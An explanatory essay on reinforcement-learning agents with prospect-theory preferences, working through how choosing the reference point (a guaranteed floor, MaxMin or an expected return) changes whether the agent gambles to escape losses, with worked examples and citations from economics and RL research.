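# Choosing a reference point so that a reward-driven agent does not gamble to escape losses

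## Why an agent that counts losses may gamble

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. It was a rival to expected utility theory, the standard model in economics, in which people rank options by the average usefulness of the wealth they would end up with. In prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss against a reference point, which is often what they have now. They tend to avoid risks when choosing among gains and take them when choosing among losses.

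Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have built agents that evaluate outcomes in this way. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) took this approach because they wanted systems such as traffic signals to produce the outcomes people prefer, and expected utility does not describe people's preferences well. An agent with human-like preferences is also inclined to take risks when facing losses, as people are. But its designer has to choose the reference point, which determines which outcomes count as losses. A designer who does not want the agent to gamble to escape losses might therefore try to set the reference point low enough that the agent never falls below it.

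### The value function

A person who considers a $20 bet on a coin toss does not normally compare two states of total wealth, one $20 higher and one $20 lower. As Kahneman and Tversky (1984) pointed out, people think of small outcomes like these as gains and losses. The value function turns such a gain or loss into subjective value. With x for the outcome and r for the reference point, its usual form is:

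```
v(x) =  (x − r)^α         if x ≥ r   (gain domain)
v(x) = −λ (r − x)^α       if x < r   (loss domain)
```

The exponent α sets the curvature. When it is below 1, each further dollar won or lost counts for less than the one before. This makes the curve S-shaped, concave above the reference point and convex below it. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion. When it is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

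The standard values, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, are medians reported in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts, then fitted the curve to each student separately.

Suppose an agent can have $500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $500 on average. With the reference point at 0 and the standard numbers, the agent values the sure $500 at 500^0.88, or about 237, and the gamble at half of 1000^0.88, or about 218. The curvature therefore makes it take the sure money. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble, the sure amount it values equally, is about $455.

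If the reference point moves to $1,000 and the payoffs stay the same, the sure $500 becomes a loss of $500, with a value of about −534. The gamble becomes an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, with a value of about −491. The agent therefore gambles, and it would turn down any sure sum below about $545 to do so.

Loss aversion plays no part in that reversal, because when every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies both options equally and drops out of the comparison. Loss aversion matters for gambles that can end above or below the reference point, where it discourages risk-taking. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they had the same chance of winning about $202.

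The same students showed both attitudes to risk. Their median certainty equivalent for an even chance of winning $100 or nothing was $36, well below the average of $50. For an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, the median was a loss of $42, so the median student would rather have gambled than pay $45 to avoid the risk. Among gambles in which the larger amount had a probability of at least one half, 88% of choices about gains were cautious and 87% of choices about losses were risk-seeking.

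Part of this pattern comes from probability weighting, the other main component of prospect theory, which replaces true probabilities with decision weights. The weights usually exaggerate small chances and understate moderate and large ones, so they can make an agent take long shots even when every outcome is a gain. The calculations here use true probabilities to isolate the effect of the value function.

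### Gambling for resurrection

Economists and political scientists call risk-taking by someone who is already losing "gambling for resurrection." Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the phrase to heads of state who intervene abroad and know far more about the intervention than their citizens do. Prorok (2013) argued that leaders held responsible for a civil war have reason to prolong it when it is going badly, since a late victory could save them from punishment. Gan (2004) argued that a shock that wipes out a bank's current profits pushes the bank to take either the least risk available or the most.

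None of these cases requires a curved value function. A leader who will lose office after either a narrow or a crushing defeat loses nothing more by fighting on, so even a risk-neutral leader, who considers only average payoffs, would do it. The leader gambles because the payoffs stop getting worse past a certain point. In prospect theory, an agent may gamble even when a larger defeat brings a proportionally larger loss, because its value function flattens as losses grow. Moving the reference point can help only with gambling caused by the shape of the value function.

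Real institutions in trouble may also not behave like this. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found mostly the opposite among distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. The banks slowed their lending, issued equity, cut dividends and reduced their debt relative to their capital. They did so to a similar extent in both periods, although regulation had changed a great deal in between, which suggests that something other than formal rules restrained them. An artificial agent may have no such restraint. If its objective contains a convex loss region and its training succeeds, it takes whichever gambles that objective ranks highest.

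### Reward, return and policy

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training ordinarily adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, so an ordinary agent is risk-neutral.

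*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) studies agents that apply the value function to the return as a whole. For such an agent, the best action can depend on how much reward it has already collected, as well as on the current state. Suppose the reference point is 0 and one step remains, in which the agent may accept an even chance of winning or losing 5. With the standard parameters, an agent that has collected +5 declines, because it values a sure 5 at about 4.1 and an even chance of 10 or 0 at about 3.8. An agent at −5 accepts, because it values a sure −5 at about −9.3 and an even chance of −10 or 0 at about −8.5. Taking the bet only when behind is a form of gambling for resurrection.

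Many agents also keep a running estimate of the reward still to come. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the reward just received plus the new estimate, minus the previous estimate. If the agent expected 10, then received 2 and now expects 5 more, the error is 2 + 5 − 10 = −3. The agent is 3 short of its previous estimate, so an estimate can also serve as a reference point.

### One agent, two bandits

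Lepel and Barakat demonstrated the switch between caution and risk-seeking in a two-armed bandit, a task with a single decision between two options, called arms. Because there is only one decision, the return is just the one reward. In their gain bandit, the safe arm always gives a reward of 2, and the risky arm gives 5 or 0 with equal chances. Their loss bandit flips the signs, so the safe arm always gives −2, and the risky arm gives −5 or 0 with equal chances.

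Lepel and Barakat trained three agents on each bandit. The first was risk-neutral. The second maximised a concave exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − e^(−ηx))/η with η = 0.5, which is a common way to make an agent cautious. The third was a prospect-theoretic agent with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and a reference point of 0. All three learned by policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the agent's objective. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and they repeated it five times with different random seeds. They kept each agent's settings the same in both bandits.

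In the gain bandit, the risk-neutral agent learned to pick the risky arm, which pays 2.5 on average, while the exponential and prospect-theoretic agents learned to take the sure 2. In the loss bandit, the risk-neutral and exponential agents accepted the sure loss of 2. Only the prospect-theoretic agent gambled, and it lost half a point more on average than if it had taken the sure loss.

The calculated values match the training results. At α = 0.6 the agent values the sure gain at 2^0.6, about 1.52, and the risky arm at half of 5^0.6, about 1.31, so it prefers the sure gain. In the loss bandit both values become negative and are multiplied by λ, which gives about −3.79 for the sure loss and −3.28 for the gamble, so it prefers the gamble. Lepel and Barakat's main text also describes a weighting function that underweights a probability of one half, though the coefficients in their appendix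 appear to leave probabilities unchanged. The preferences are the same either way, because the value function alone produces them and underweighting one half would strengthen both.

The result depends on α. With the standard value of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the agent would value the loss gamble the same as a sure loss of about 2.27. That is better than the gamble's average loss of 2.5 but worse than a sure loss of 2, so the agent would choose the sure loss. It would also take the risky arm in the gain bandit. The reversal appears only when α is below about 0.76. A convex loss region makes gambles among losses worth more to the agent than their average, but whether the agent takes one depends on how much better the sure option is than that average.

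### Three ways to change the problem

Flipping the signs of the outcomes moves them to the other side of zero, but it also reverses which arm is better on average, which is why the risk-neutral agent switched arms too. The prospect-theoretic agent's switch therefore doesn't show that a designer could restore its caution by moving the zero. A cleaner comparison would keep the loss bandit fixed and move only the reference point. Lepel and Barakat did not do this with their bandits (they varied the reference point in a separate trading experiment), but the result is easy to calculate.

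The table gives the calculation for their prospect-theoretic agent, along with two other changes that a designer might make to the loss bandit.

| Change to the loss bandit | Safe arm, measured from r | Risky arm, measured from r | Better arm on average | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, r = 0 | −2 | 0 or −5 | Safe | Risky |
| Move r to −5 | +3 | +5 or 0 | Safe | Safe |
| Add 5 to every reward, r = 0 | +3 | +5 or 0 | Safe | Safe |
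| Flip the signs, r = 0 | +2 | +5 or 0 | Risky | Safe |

Moving the reference point changes only r in the value function. The rewards and the ranking of the arms by average reward stay the same. A risk-neutral agent has no r, so its choice would not change. For the prospect-theoretic agent, moving the reference point is enough to switch its choice from gambling to playing safe.

Adding a constant to the rewards has the same effect here as lowering the reference point by that amount, since the value function depends only on the difference x − r. This equivalence can fail when a task has many steps. A constant added at every step contributes three times its value to the return of a three-step episode and ten times its value to that of a ten-step episode. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the constant gives it a new reason to prefer long or short episodes. Applying a reference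 point once, to the whole return, avoids this problem.

Adding a constant to every outcome can change human choices too. Tversky and Kahneman asked their subjects what prize x would make an even chance of −$50 or x as attractive as an even chance of −$20 or $50. The median answer was $112, so the subjects wanted an extra $62 on the upside for an extra $30 of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, which turned every outcome into a gain. If the constant made no difference, the median answer would also have risen by $70, to $182. It was only $149, so the subjects now wanted just $29 more on the upside for the same $30 difference on the downside. An extra $70 is also more money for a person, but a constant can be added to an artificial agent's reward without changing anything else in the world.

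**Changing the payoffs** alters the differences between outcomes. Flipping the signs does this, as would halving the worst loss or lowering the safe arm's payoff. Such a change can alter which option is better on average, which gives even a risk-neutral agent reason to choose differently. It may be the right remedy when the payoffs are at fault, as with the leader who faces the same punishment for any defeat. But an agent that becomes cautious after its payoffs change is solving a different problem, and its caution may be a mistake. In the last row of the table, the safe arm earns half a point less on average than the gamble.

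## A guaranteed floor as the reference point

Moving the reference point of the loss bandit to −5 made the agent take the sure loss. The worst reward in that task is −5, so every outcome then counts as a gain or as zero. A floor is a reference point at or below the worst possible outcome. An agent with a floor never enters the convex loss region. If it also uses true probabilities, it takes a risk only if doing so raises its average return.

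### The condition and its proof

Let G be an episode's return, which may vary by chance, and let m be its average. Suppose that α is between 0 and 1 and that r is no higher than the worst return any policy can produce. Then the agent prefers a sure return of m to a varying return G.

Because G never falls below r, the agent values each possible return x at v(x) = (x − r)^α. This curve is concave, so it lies below any line that touches it, except at the point of contact. For the line that touches it at m,

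```
v(x) ≤ v(m) + v′(m)(x − m)
```

with equality only at x = m. Now average both sides over the possible returns. The difference x − m averages to zero, so the last term disappears, leaving E[v(G)] ≤ v(m). If G varies at all, some returns differ from m and the inequality is strict. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about concave functions.

The agent rejects every fair gamble, meaning one whose average payoff equals the sure amount on offer, and every gamble with a lower average. It can still accept a gamble with a higher average if the difference is large enough.

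Few policies produce a sure return, but the argument also applies when both policies have uncertain returns. Suppose policy B produces the same return as policy A plus noise that averages zero whatever A's return is. Applying the inequality to each possible return of A shows that an agent with a guaranteed floor as its reference point prefers A to B.

In the loss bandit with r = −5, the sure loss of 2 is 3 above the reference point and has a value of 3^0.6, or about 1.93. The gamble has a value of half of 5^0.6, or about 1.31, so Lepel and Barakat's agent no longer prefers it.

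A floor also changes how the agent behaves when it has fallen behind. In the earlier example with one step left, the agent with r = 0 took an even bet of 5 when its return so far was −5, but not when it was +5. The worst possible final return in that example is −10, so a reference point at the floor is r = −10. With this r and the standard parameters, the agent declines the bet in both positions. Instead of gambling for resurrection, it is more careful when behind, and would give up about 0.45 to avoid the bet at −5 but only about 0.10 at +5.

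Some tasks do not need a floor. An agent with r above the worst return accepts some fair gambles among outcomes below r, but a particular task may not include any of them. In other tasks, the sure option may be so much better on average that the agent takes it anyway, as in the loss bandit at α = 0.88. The floor is useful because it works even when we don't know which gambles the agent will face.

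A designer can often calculate a floor without studying the task closely. Lepel and Barakat assume that every reward lies between −r_max and r_max and that an episode lasts a fixed number of steps, H. No return can then be lower than −H × r_max. For 200 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, that bound is −200. It may be far below anything that happens in practice, since even a bad policy rarely gets the worst reward at every step. (This floor applies once, to the whole return. A floor for each time step is a different device with its own difficulties.)

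### What a low floor costs

Any number below the worst return satisfies the condition, but a designer who chooses a very low one to be safe also changes how cautious the agent is, because its caution depends on how far its outcomes are from the reference point. The table gives the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or 100, which is worth 50 on average, for an agent with the standard parameters and no probability weighting.

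| Reference point | Where the outcomes fall | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | Both far above it | 49.9 |
| 0 | One at it, one above | 45.5 |
| 50 | One below, one above | 38.3 |
| 100 | One below, one at it | 54.5 |

The agent is risk-seeking only at r = 100, where it would turn down a sure 54 to gamble. It is most cautious at r = 50, where the gamble's outcomes fall on both sides of the reference point and loss aversion applies. At r = −1000 it is close to risk-neutral, valuing the gamble at almost its full average.

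The usual measure of local risk aversion is the curvature of the value function divided by its slope. Above the reference point, this is

```
−v″(x) / v′(x) = (1 − α) / (x − r)
```

To avoid a gamble that is small compared with its distance from r, the agent gives up an average reward of about half the variance times 0.12 divided by that distance. An even chance of 0 or 100 has a variance of 2,500. With r = −1000, its average is 1,050 above r, so the agent gives up about ½ × 2,500 × 0.12 / 1,050, or 0.14. Loss aversion has no effect here, because λ applies only below r. The remaining risk aversion comes from the slight curvature of the value function for gains, and it shrinks as the floor is lowered.

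If the prize rises from 100 to 101 and the alternative is a sure 50, the two agents choose differently. The agent with r = 0 still takes the sure 50, since it values the gamble at about 45.9. The agent with r = −1000 values the gamble at about 50.4 and takes it, accepting an even chance of getting nothing for half a point more on average.

Lowering α does not solve this. It makes the value function more curved over gains, but the certainty equivalent with r = −1000 falls only to about 48.8 as α approaches 0. No value of α between 0 and 1 makes this agent as cautious about the gamble as the standard agent with r = 0. Lowering α also makes the value function more convex over losses, which increases the damage if the floor turns out to be wrong.

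The curvature is weak even by the standards of economic models of cautious people. In *Sticks or Carrots?*, a study of how shareholders should pay loss-averse chief executives, Dittmann, Maug and Spalt point out that the value function for gains has the same form as a common utility function in economics. The utility function measures wealth from the worst case, while the value function measures it from the reference point. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, which sets how cautious the person is, equals 1 − α, or 0.12. Studies of executive pay often use coefficients between 2 and 3. Dittmann and colleagues calculate that an executive with a coefficient of 0.1 would invest ten times their wealth in the stock market, and they regard values that low as highly implausible.

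The agent is still cautious about gambles large enough to reach the floor. With r = −1000, it values an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning 1,100 at about −45, although the gamble gains 50 on average. A low floor leaves the agent nearly indifferent to ordinary risks and averse to extreme ones, which may suit a task where only extreme losses matter. A designer who wants the agent to avoid everyday risks needs a floor close to its usual returns, or some other source of caution.

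### The best amount the agent can guarantee

Loss aversion is a stronger source of caution, and a designer can keep it by setting r at the best amount the agent can secure for certain. This is usually higher than the worst possible outcome:

```
floor:    the lowest return that any policy can produce
MaxMin:   the highest return that some policy can guarantee
```

*Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) studies MaxMin as one of six rules people might use to choose a reference point. In the paper's example, one option gives an even chance of 100 or 0, and the other gives 75 with a chance of one quarter and 25 otherwise. The worst outcomes of the two options are 0 and 25, and MaxMin sets the reference point r to the larger, 25. This makes 75 and 100 gains and 0 a loss.

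With the standard parameters and true probabilities, raising the reference point from the floor of 0 to r = 25 changes the agent's choice. At 0, the agent values the first option at 28.8 and the second at 23.9, so it takes the first, which has the higher average. At 25, the values are 3.2 and 7.8, so it takes the second, giving up 12.5 on average for the certainty of at least 25.

The difference is also large in a choice between an even chance of 0 or 100 and a sure amount. Under MaxMin, the sure amount becomes the reference point, so the agent gambles only if the possible gain outweighs the possible loss, which it counts more than double. It therefore takes any sure amount above about 28.5, whereas with the floor of 0 it would hold out for at least 45.5. In the loss bandit, MaxMin sets r = −2, and Lepel and Barakat's agent would value the sure loss at 0 and the gamble at about −1.66.

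But MaxMin does not keep the agent out of the convex loss region. Suppose the agent has three options:

- a sure 0
- an even chance of 100 or −20
- a 50% chance of 100, a 25% chance of −40 and a 25% chance of 0

The second and third options both average 40, but the third replaces the second's loss of 20 with a further gamble between −40 and 0. MaxMin sets r = 0. The agent then values the three options at 0, 13.1 and 14.3, so it chooses the third, which adds risk without raising the average. With r = −40, the values are 25.7, 45.7 and 45.1, and it chooses the second. The same problem arises over several steps when an agent takes a favorable gamble, loses, and then has to act from below its reference point.

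People seem to use both kinds of reference point. Baillon and colleagues asked 139 students and employees at the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices each between gambles, with prizes of up to a week's average salary. They estimated which rule best described each person's choices, and MaxMin and the status quo each accounted for about 30% of the subjects. The status quo was the fee everyone received for taking part. Every prize came on top of that fee, so people who used it as their reference point could not lose, which made it in effect a floor. The estimated loss aversion was 2.34, close to the standard 2.25.

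The choices were noisy. When the experimenters repeated five of the questions, subjects gave the same answer 68.7% of the time. Still, a reanalysis in *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) supports the idea that different people use different reference points. It tested whether simple decision rules, such as picking the option whose most likely payoff is highest, could organize the choices more neatly than standard models predict. For ordinary cumulative prospect theory, 14% of subjects showed significantly more of this regularity than the model could produce. For a model with a separate reference point rule for each subject, the figure was 1.4%.

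For a designer who wants an agent to share people's preferences, this is some evidence for both a floor and MaxMin, but it does not show which is safer. MaxMin makes the agent reluctant to leave a guaranteed position, while a floor prevents it from becoming risk-seeking afterwards.

### When the floor is wrong or missing

Suppose a designer believes that returns cannot fall below −20 and sets r = −20, but a fault in the environment makes returns as low as −100 possible. The agent must then choose between a sure −60 and an even chance of −20 or −100. With the standard parameters, it values the sure return at about −57.8 and the gamble at about −53.2, so it gambles. With r = −100, it would have taken the sure −60. The mistaken floor therefore doesn't affect the agent's good behavior in the conditions the designer expected, but makes it risk-seeking when returns can fall below the floor.

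Below the floor, the agent also prefers rare disasters to more frequent, smaller failures. A 1% chance of falling 1,000 below r and a 10% chance of falling 100 below it have the same average shortfall of 10, if the agent otherwise finishes exactly at r. The agent values the first at −9.8 and the second at −12.9, so it chooses the first. Loss aversion makes the agent reluctant to cross the floor, but this doesn't help when every option crosses it.

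Testing can easily miss the worst case. An outcome that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 test episodes. The worst return seen in testing is therefore a poor estimate of the worst return possible. A bound calculated from the limits on rewards and episode length is safer, if those limits actually hold.

Some tasks have no floor. If a robot gets −1 for every second until it reaches its goal, and nothing else ends the episode, its return can fall without limit. The same is true if the reward includes normally distributed noise, which has no lowest value. A time limit creates a floor in the first case, but it changes the task. In the second, the designer can only choose a reference point that the return is unlikely to fall below. Even if the floor is correct, an agent that updates its own reference point may stop using it.

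A safety margin protects against misjudgment, but it also makes the agent less cautious. For an even chance of 0 or 100, moving r from 0 to −100 raises the certainty equivalent from 45.5 to 49.0, so the agent would give up only 1 to avoid the risk instead of 4.5.

A designer who cannot trust any floor could instead make the value function straight or concave below r. De Meza and Webb's (2007) model of managers' pay, for example, assumes a manager who is averse to risk among losses too. Without a convex region, an agent can still be loss-averse, but it no longer seeks risk to escape losses. Prospect theory includes that risk-seeking, so this is a poor choice if the aim is to reproduce human preferences in full.

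### Cutting off losses makes gambling pay

A designer might raise the worst outcome to the reference point instead of lowering the reference point to the worst outcome. If the agent's reward can never fall below 0, then r = 0 is a floor. But this changes the payoffs as well as how the agent values them, and it can cause the gambling it was meant to prevent.

An agent can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that gives 80 with probability 0.2 and −20 otherwise. The gamble averages 0. The table shows the standard agent's values with the real payoffs and with 0 in place of −20.

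| Payoffs | Reference point | Sure 10 | Gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 7.6 | −15.7 | Sure 10 |
| Real | −20 | 19.9 | 11.5 | Sure 10 |
| Losses replaced by 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 9.5 | Gamble |
| Losses replaced by 0 | −20 | 19.9 | 22.7 | Gamble |

With the original payoffs, the agent does not gamble even when r = 0. It starts gambling when the losses are removed from its reward, and lowering the reference point afterwards does not stop it. Removing the losses raises the gamble's average payoff from 0 to 16, so a risk-neutral agent would take it too. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only gambles that are fair in the payoffs the agent actually receives.

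The agent now receives max(x, 0), which is flat below zero and rises above it. This payoff is convex, so spreading outcomes around zero raises its average. The concave value function makes that spread less attractive, but at α = 0.88 the effect is too weak to make the agent refuse the gamble. In this example with r = 0, it would refuse only if α were below about 0.77.

Owners of indebted companies have the same kind of incentive. Limited liability caps their losses at what they invested, and their lenders bear the rest. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and borrows $100 million. The entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to choose long shots, because he would keep most of the gains if they succeeded, while the creditors would bear most of the losses if they failed. Jensen and Meckling gave this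 as one reason lenders do not finance large firms almost entirely with debt.

Reward clipping can have the same effect on an artificial agent. Engineers sometimes clip rewards to make training more stable, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Suppose the lower limit is −1, and the agent can either accept a certain loss of 2 or take a gamble with equal chances of losing nothing and losing 100. After clipping, the certain loss becomes −1 and the gamble averages −0.5. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the gamble, although its real average loss is 50. Clipping each step separately can also make a single crash with a reward of −100 look better than two steps with rewards of −1 each. The system's owner or users still bear the full loss, like Jensen and Meckling's creditors.

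However, cutting off losses does not always increase risk-taking, as research on managers paid with stock options shows. Such an option pays the amount by which an asset's value exceeds a set price, and nothing if it falls short. *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) works out how a risk-averse manager would invest assets on which they hold such an option. Under the manager's best strategy, the assets end up worth either far more or far less than the set price. The manager increases volatility without limit as the assets' value approaches zero. Yet in some situations the manager takes less risk than they would with their own money, and giving them more options makes them reduce volatility.

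The second result makes sense when the assets are well above the set price. The option then gains and loses value along with the assets, so a manager with many options could already lose a lot if the assets fall. Ross (2004) also argued that options may make risk-averse managers more cautious. The evidence from companies is mixed, according to *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*. Among the studies it cites, DeFusco, Johnson and Zorn (1990), Guay (1999), and Shue and Townsend (2017) found that firms' stock returns became more volatile as managers' option pay increased.

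These findings suggest checking how close an agent usually is to the cut-off and how risk-averse it is. A clipped reward does little harm if the agent never comes near the cut-off. But an agent with α = 0.88 is much less risk-averse than most models assume managers to be, so its risk aversion does less to keep it from gambling when it does come near.

### When failure ends the episode

Losses can also stop growing because the task ends, for example when a trading program loses its account or a robot breaks. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studied risk-neutral agents in tasks with a permanent failure state. The agent's position is its distance from failure, and each action raises or lowers it. Rewards equal the change in position, future rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones, and failure carries a penalty.

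In one of Chen's declining environments, the safe action moves the agent down by 16. The risky action moves it up by 30 with probability 0.4 and down by 50 otherwise, an average fall of 18. The safe action is better on average for a single step, but the agent takes the risky one whenever it is within 16 of failure, because the safe action would then make failure certain, while the gamble might postpone it. In all 69 declining environments that Chen tested, the agent gambled in the positions nearest failure.

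A floor would not stop this. Suppose the agent is 10 above failure, the penalty for failure is 100,000, and each step of delay reduces the penalty's present weight by 5%. Losing the gamble gives a return only 34 lower than the safe action does, while winning gives one at least 13,500 higher. The gamble is very favorable when judged by the whole return, so a prospect-theoretic agent with its reference point at the worst return would take it too.

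The agent does the opposite when safe play leads away from failure. In one of Chen's growing environments, the safe action moves the agent up by 1. The risky action moves it up by 24 with probability 0.65 and down by 30 otherwise, an average rise of 5.1. The agent plays safe in the 30 positions nearest failure, even though the gamble is better on average for a single step. The designer of a task with a failure state can therefore do more by providing a safe way back than by adjusting the reference point. That might be an option to stop and ask for help, with a smaller penalty than for failing.

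### Pay contracts for loss-averse managers

Shareholders who hire a loss-averse manager face a version of the designer's problem, except that they choose the payoffs and take the reference point as given. Dittmann and colleagues modeled a chief executive who compares pay with a reference wage. The shareholders want the cheapest contract that makes the executive accept the job and work hard enough. They cannot observe effort, so they tie pay to the stock price, and pay cannot fall below some minimum.

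In the best contract, pay is never between the minimum and the reference wage. If the minimum is 0 and the reference wage is 100, the executive would rather have an even chance of 0 or 100 than a sure 50, and the lottery costs the shareholders the same on average. The same is true of any other amount between the two. The shareholders do better still by linking the outcome to performance, paying the minimum when the stock price is below a threshold and more than the reference wage when it is above. Pay then drops suddenly when the stock price falls below the threshold, much as it would if the executive were fired.

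The size of the reference wage determines how important this drop is. Dittmann and colleagues fitted the model to the contracts of 595 American chief executives, using data from 2004 and 2005. They tried reference wages ranging from the previous year's salary and bonus to that amount plus the full market value of the executive's shares and options. With low reference wages, the drop was unlikely, and almost all the incentive came from pay that rose with the stock price. With the highest reference wage, the probability of the drop reached 20%, and the threat of the drop provided most of the incentive. The model matched real contracts best when the reference wage was the previous year's salary and bonus plus 10% of the value of the shares and options.

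This supports keeping the reference point low, and it suggests another way to deal with the convex region, which is to arrange the payoffs so that no outcome falls inside it. But the executive in the model controls only effort, and the stock's volatility is fixed, so we can't tell from the model whether the executive would gamble. An agent that can choose its own risks might gamble under such a contract. Once it expects to finish below the threshold, a worse result wouldn't lower its payoff any further, so an unlikely bet that could bring it back above the threshold becomes attractive.

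## An expected value as the reference point

A designer who has no trustworthy floor can usually still estimate an average return. The designer can run an existing controller for a few hundred episodes and set r to its mean return, so that the agent counts any higher return as a gain.

Setting the reference point r to an expected value cannot keep the agent out of the loss domain. A gamble that averages r and sometimes pays more must also sometimes pay less, so among options with that average, only a sure payment of r avoids losses. Some gambles fall short almost every time. For example, a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing averages 1, so with r = 1 it ends in a loss 99% of the time.

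### Loss aversion supplies the caution

With r at 50, the standard agent values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 38.3, as the previous section's table showed. Near the benchmark, all of this caution comes from loss aversion, and curvature slightly reduces it. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the possible gain and loss of 50 cancel exactly, so the agent values the gamble at its average of 50, whatever α is. With loss aversion but no curvature (α = 1), it values the gamble at 36.1.

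With r = 50, stronger curvature reduces the agent's caution further. At α = 0.5, the agent values the gamble at 46.1, compared with only 25 when r is at the floor of 0. With r = 50, a sure amount just under 50 is a small loss, and the value function is steepest for small losses, so the agent prefers the gamble to any sure amount below 46.1.

The benchmark works best when the agent can secure it for certain. When the agent chooses between that sure amount and a gamble that might pay less, the benchmark is the same as the MaxMin reference point and makes the agent just as reluctant to gamble.

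### Which fair gambles the agent accepts

An even chance is a special case, because the gain and the loss are the same size. Take instead a gamble that pays G with probability p and 0 otherwise, with r at its mean, pG. Winning puts the agent (1 − p)G above the reference point, and losing puts it pG below. The mean for sure has a value of 0, so, without probability weighting, the agent prefers the gamble if

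```
p · [(1 − p)G]^α  >  λ · (1 − p) · [pG]^α
```

G^α appears on both sides and cancels, so the size of the prize makes no difference. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) · p^α leaves

```
[p / (1 − p)]^(1 − α)  >  λ

p / (1 − p)  >  λ^(1 / (1 − α))
```

The agent chooses the gamble over getting its mean for certain only if the odds of winning exceed λ^(1/(1−α)). This threshold is about 861 to 1 with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, and about 5 to 1 with α = 0.5 and the same λ. For Lepel and Barakat's agent, with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, it is about 10 to 1.

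The lower figures are realistic for an agent meant to copy people. Baillon and colleagues estimated α at about 0.5 and λ at between 2 and 2.5 in every version of their model, which puts the threshold between 4 to 1 and about 6 to 1. In their model, people also get some satisfaction from the money itself, apart from gains and losses. This does not affect the condition, because a gamble and its mean pay the same on average.

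An agent with its reference point at the mean therefore refuses every fair gamble that offers a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a small loss. It can accept a fair gamble with frequent small gains and a rare large loss. Suppose α = 0.5, λ = 2.25 and the agent can stay at the benchmark for certain. It turns down a 10% chance of gaining 9 with a 90% chance of losing 1, but accepts a 90% chance of gaining 1 with a 10% chance of losing 9, although both gambles average zero. It would accept the second gamble even if the possible loss were almost 16, when it would lose about 0.7 on average.

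The standard agent behaves this way only when the loss is much rarer. For a near-certain gain of 1, it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing up to about 13,970, for an average net loss of 0.4. At 1 in a million, it would accept a loss of up to about 2.6 million, for an average net loss of 1.6. If the possible loss has no limit, neither does the average net loss it will accept. It accepts these bets because it treats a loss 100 times as large as only about 58 times as bad.

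In *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) showed that a firm could design gambles that take arbitrarily large amounts of money, on average, from consumers with these preferences. Their result holds for virtually every version of prospect theory in use.

Probability weighting makes an agent less willing to risk rare disasters, but it also makes long shots more attractive, so adding it replaces one problem with another.

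### After a bad start

An expected value used as the reference point can also stop protecting against gambles to escape losses partway through a task. Suppose an episode has two rounds, and the agent applies its value function to the total reward, with a reference point of r = 100. The first round gives a random reward of 0, 50 or 100, which averages 50. In the second round, the agent can take a sure 50 or a gamble that gives either 100 or 0. An agent that always takes the sure 50 averages 100 in total, so at the start it seems to be at its reference point.

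The table shows how likely the prize must be before the standard agent gives up the sure 50. A risk-neutral agent would need a 50% chance in every row.

| First-round reward | Benchmark, r = 100 | Floor, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 54% |
| 50 | 69% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 51% |

After an average first round, the agent is very cautious. Taking the sure 50 puts it exactly at the benchmark, while gambling leads to a gain or loss of 50, with the loss counting 2.25 times as much. After a first round of 0, it can reach the benchmark only by gambling and winning. The sure 50 leaves it 50 short, and losing the gamble leaves it 100 short. It now accepts gambles that are worse on average than the sure 50. With α = 0.5, it would give up the sure 50 for any chance of 100 above 29%. The bad first round has put it in the convex loss region that the benchmark seemed to avoid at the start, whereas the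 agent with a floor is most careful after the same bad luck.

Models of investors show a similar pattern. In *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (2007), an investor who starts at the reference point does best to buy no risky assets, provided loss aversion is strong enough for the problem to have a solution. One who starts below it needs to get back to it as soon as possible. *Consumption and Portfolio Choice Under Loss Aversion and Endogenous Updating* describes an investor whose reference level changes over time, and who is conservative in normal conditions and typically bolder in both good and bad ones.

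Evidence for this comes from the game show "Deal or No Deal," where people play for large sums. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) cites a study of the show by Post and colleagues. Each contestant holds a case containing an unknown prize and gradually learns which prizes are not in it. At each stage, a "bank" offers a sure amount in exchange for the case. Contestants turned down better offers after bad news in the last few rounds.

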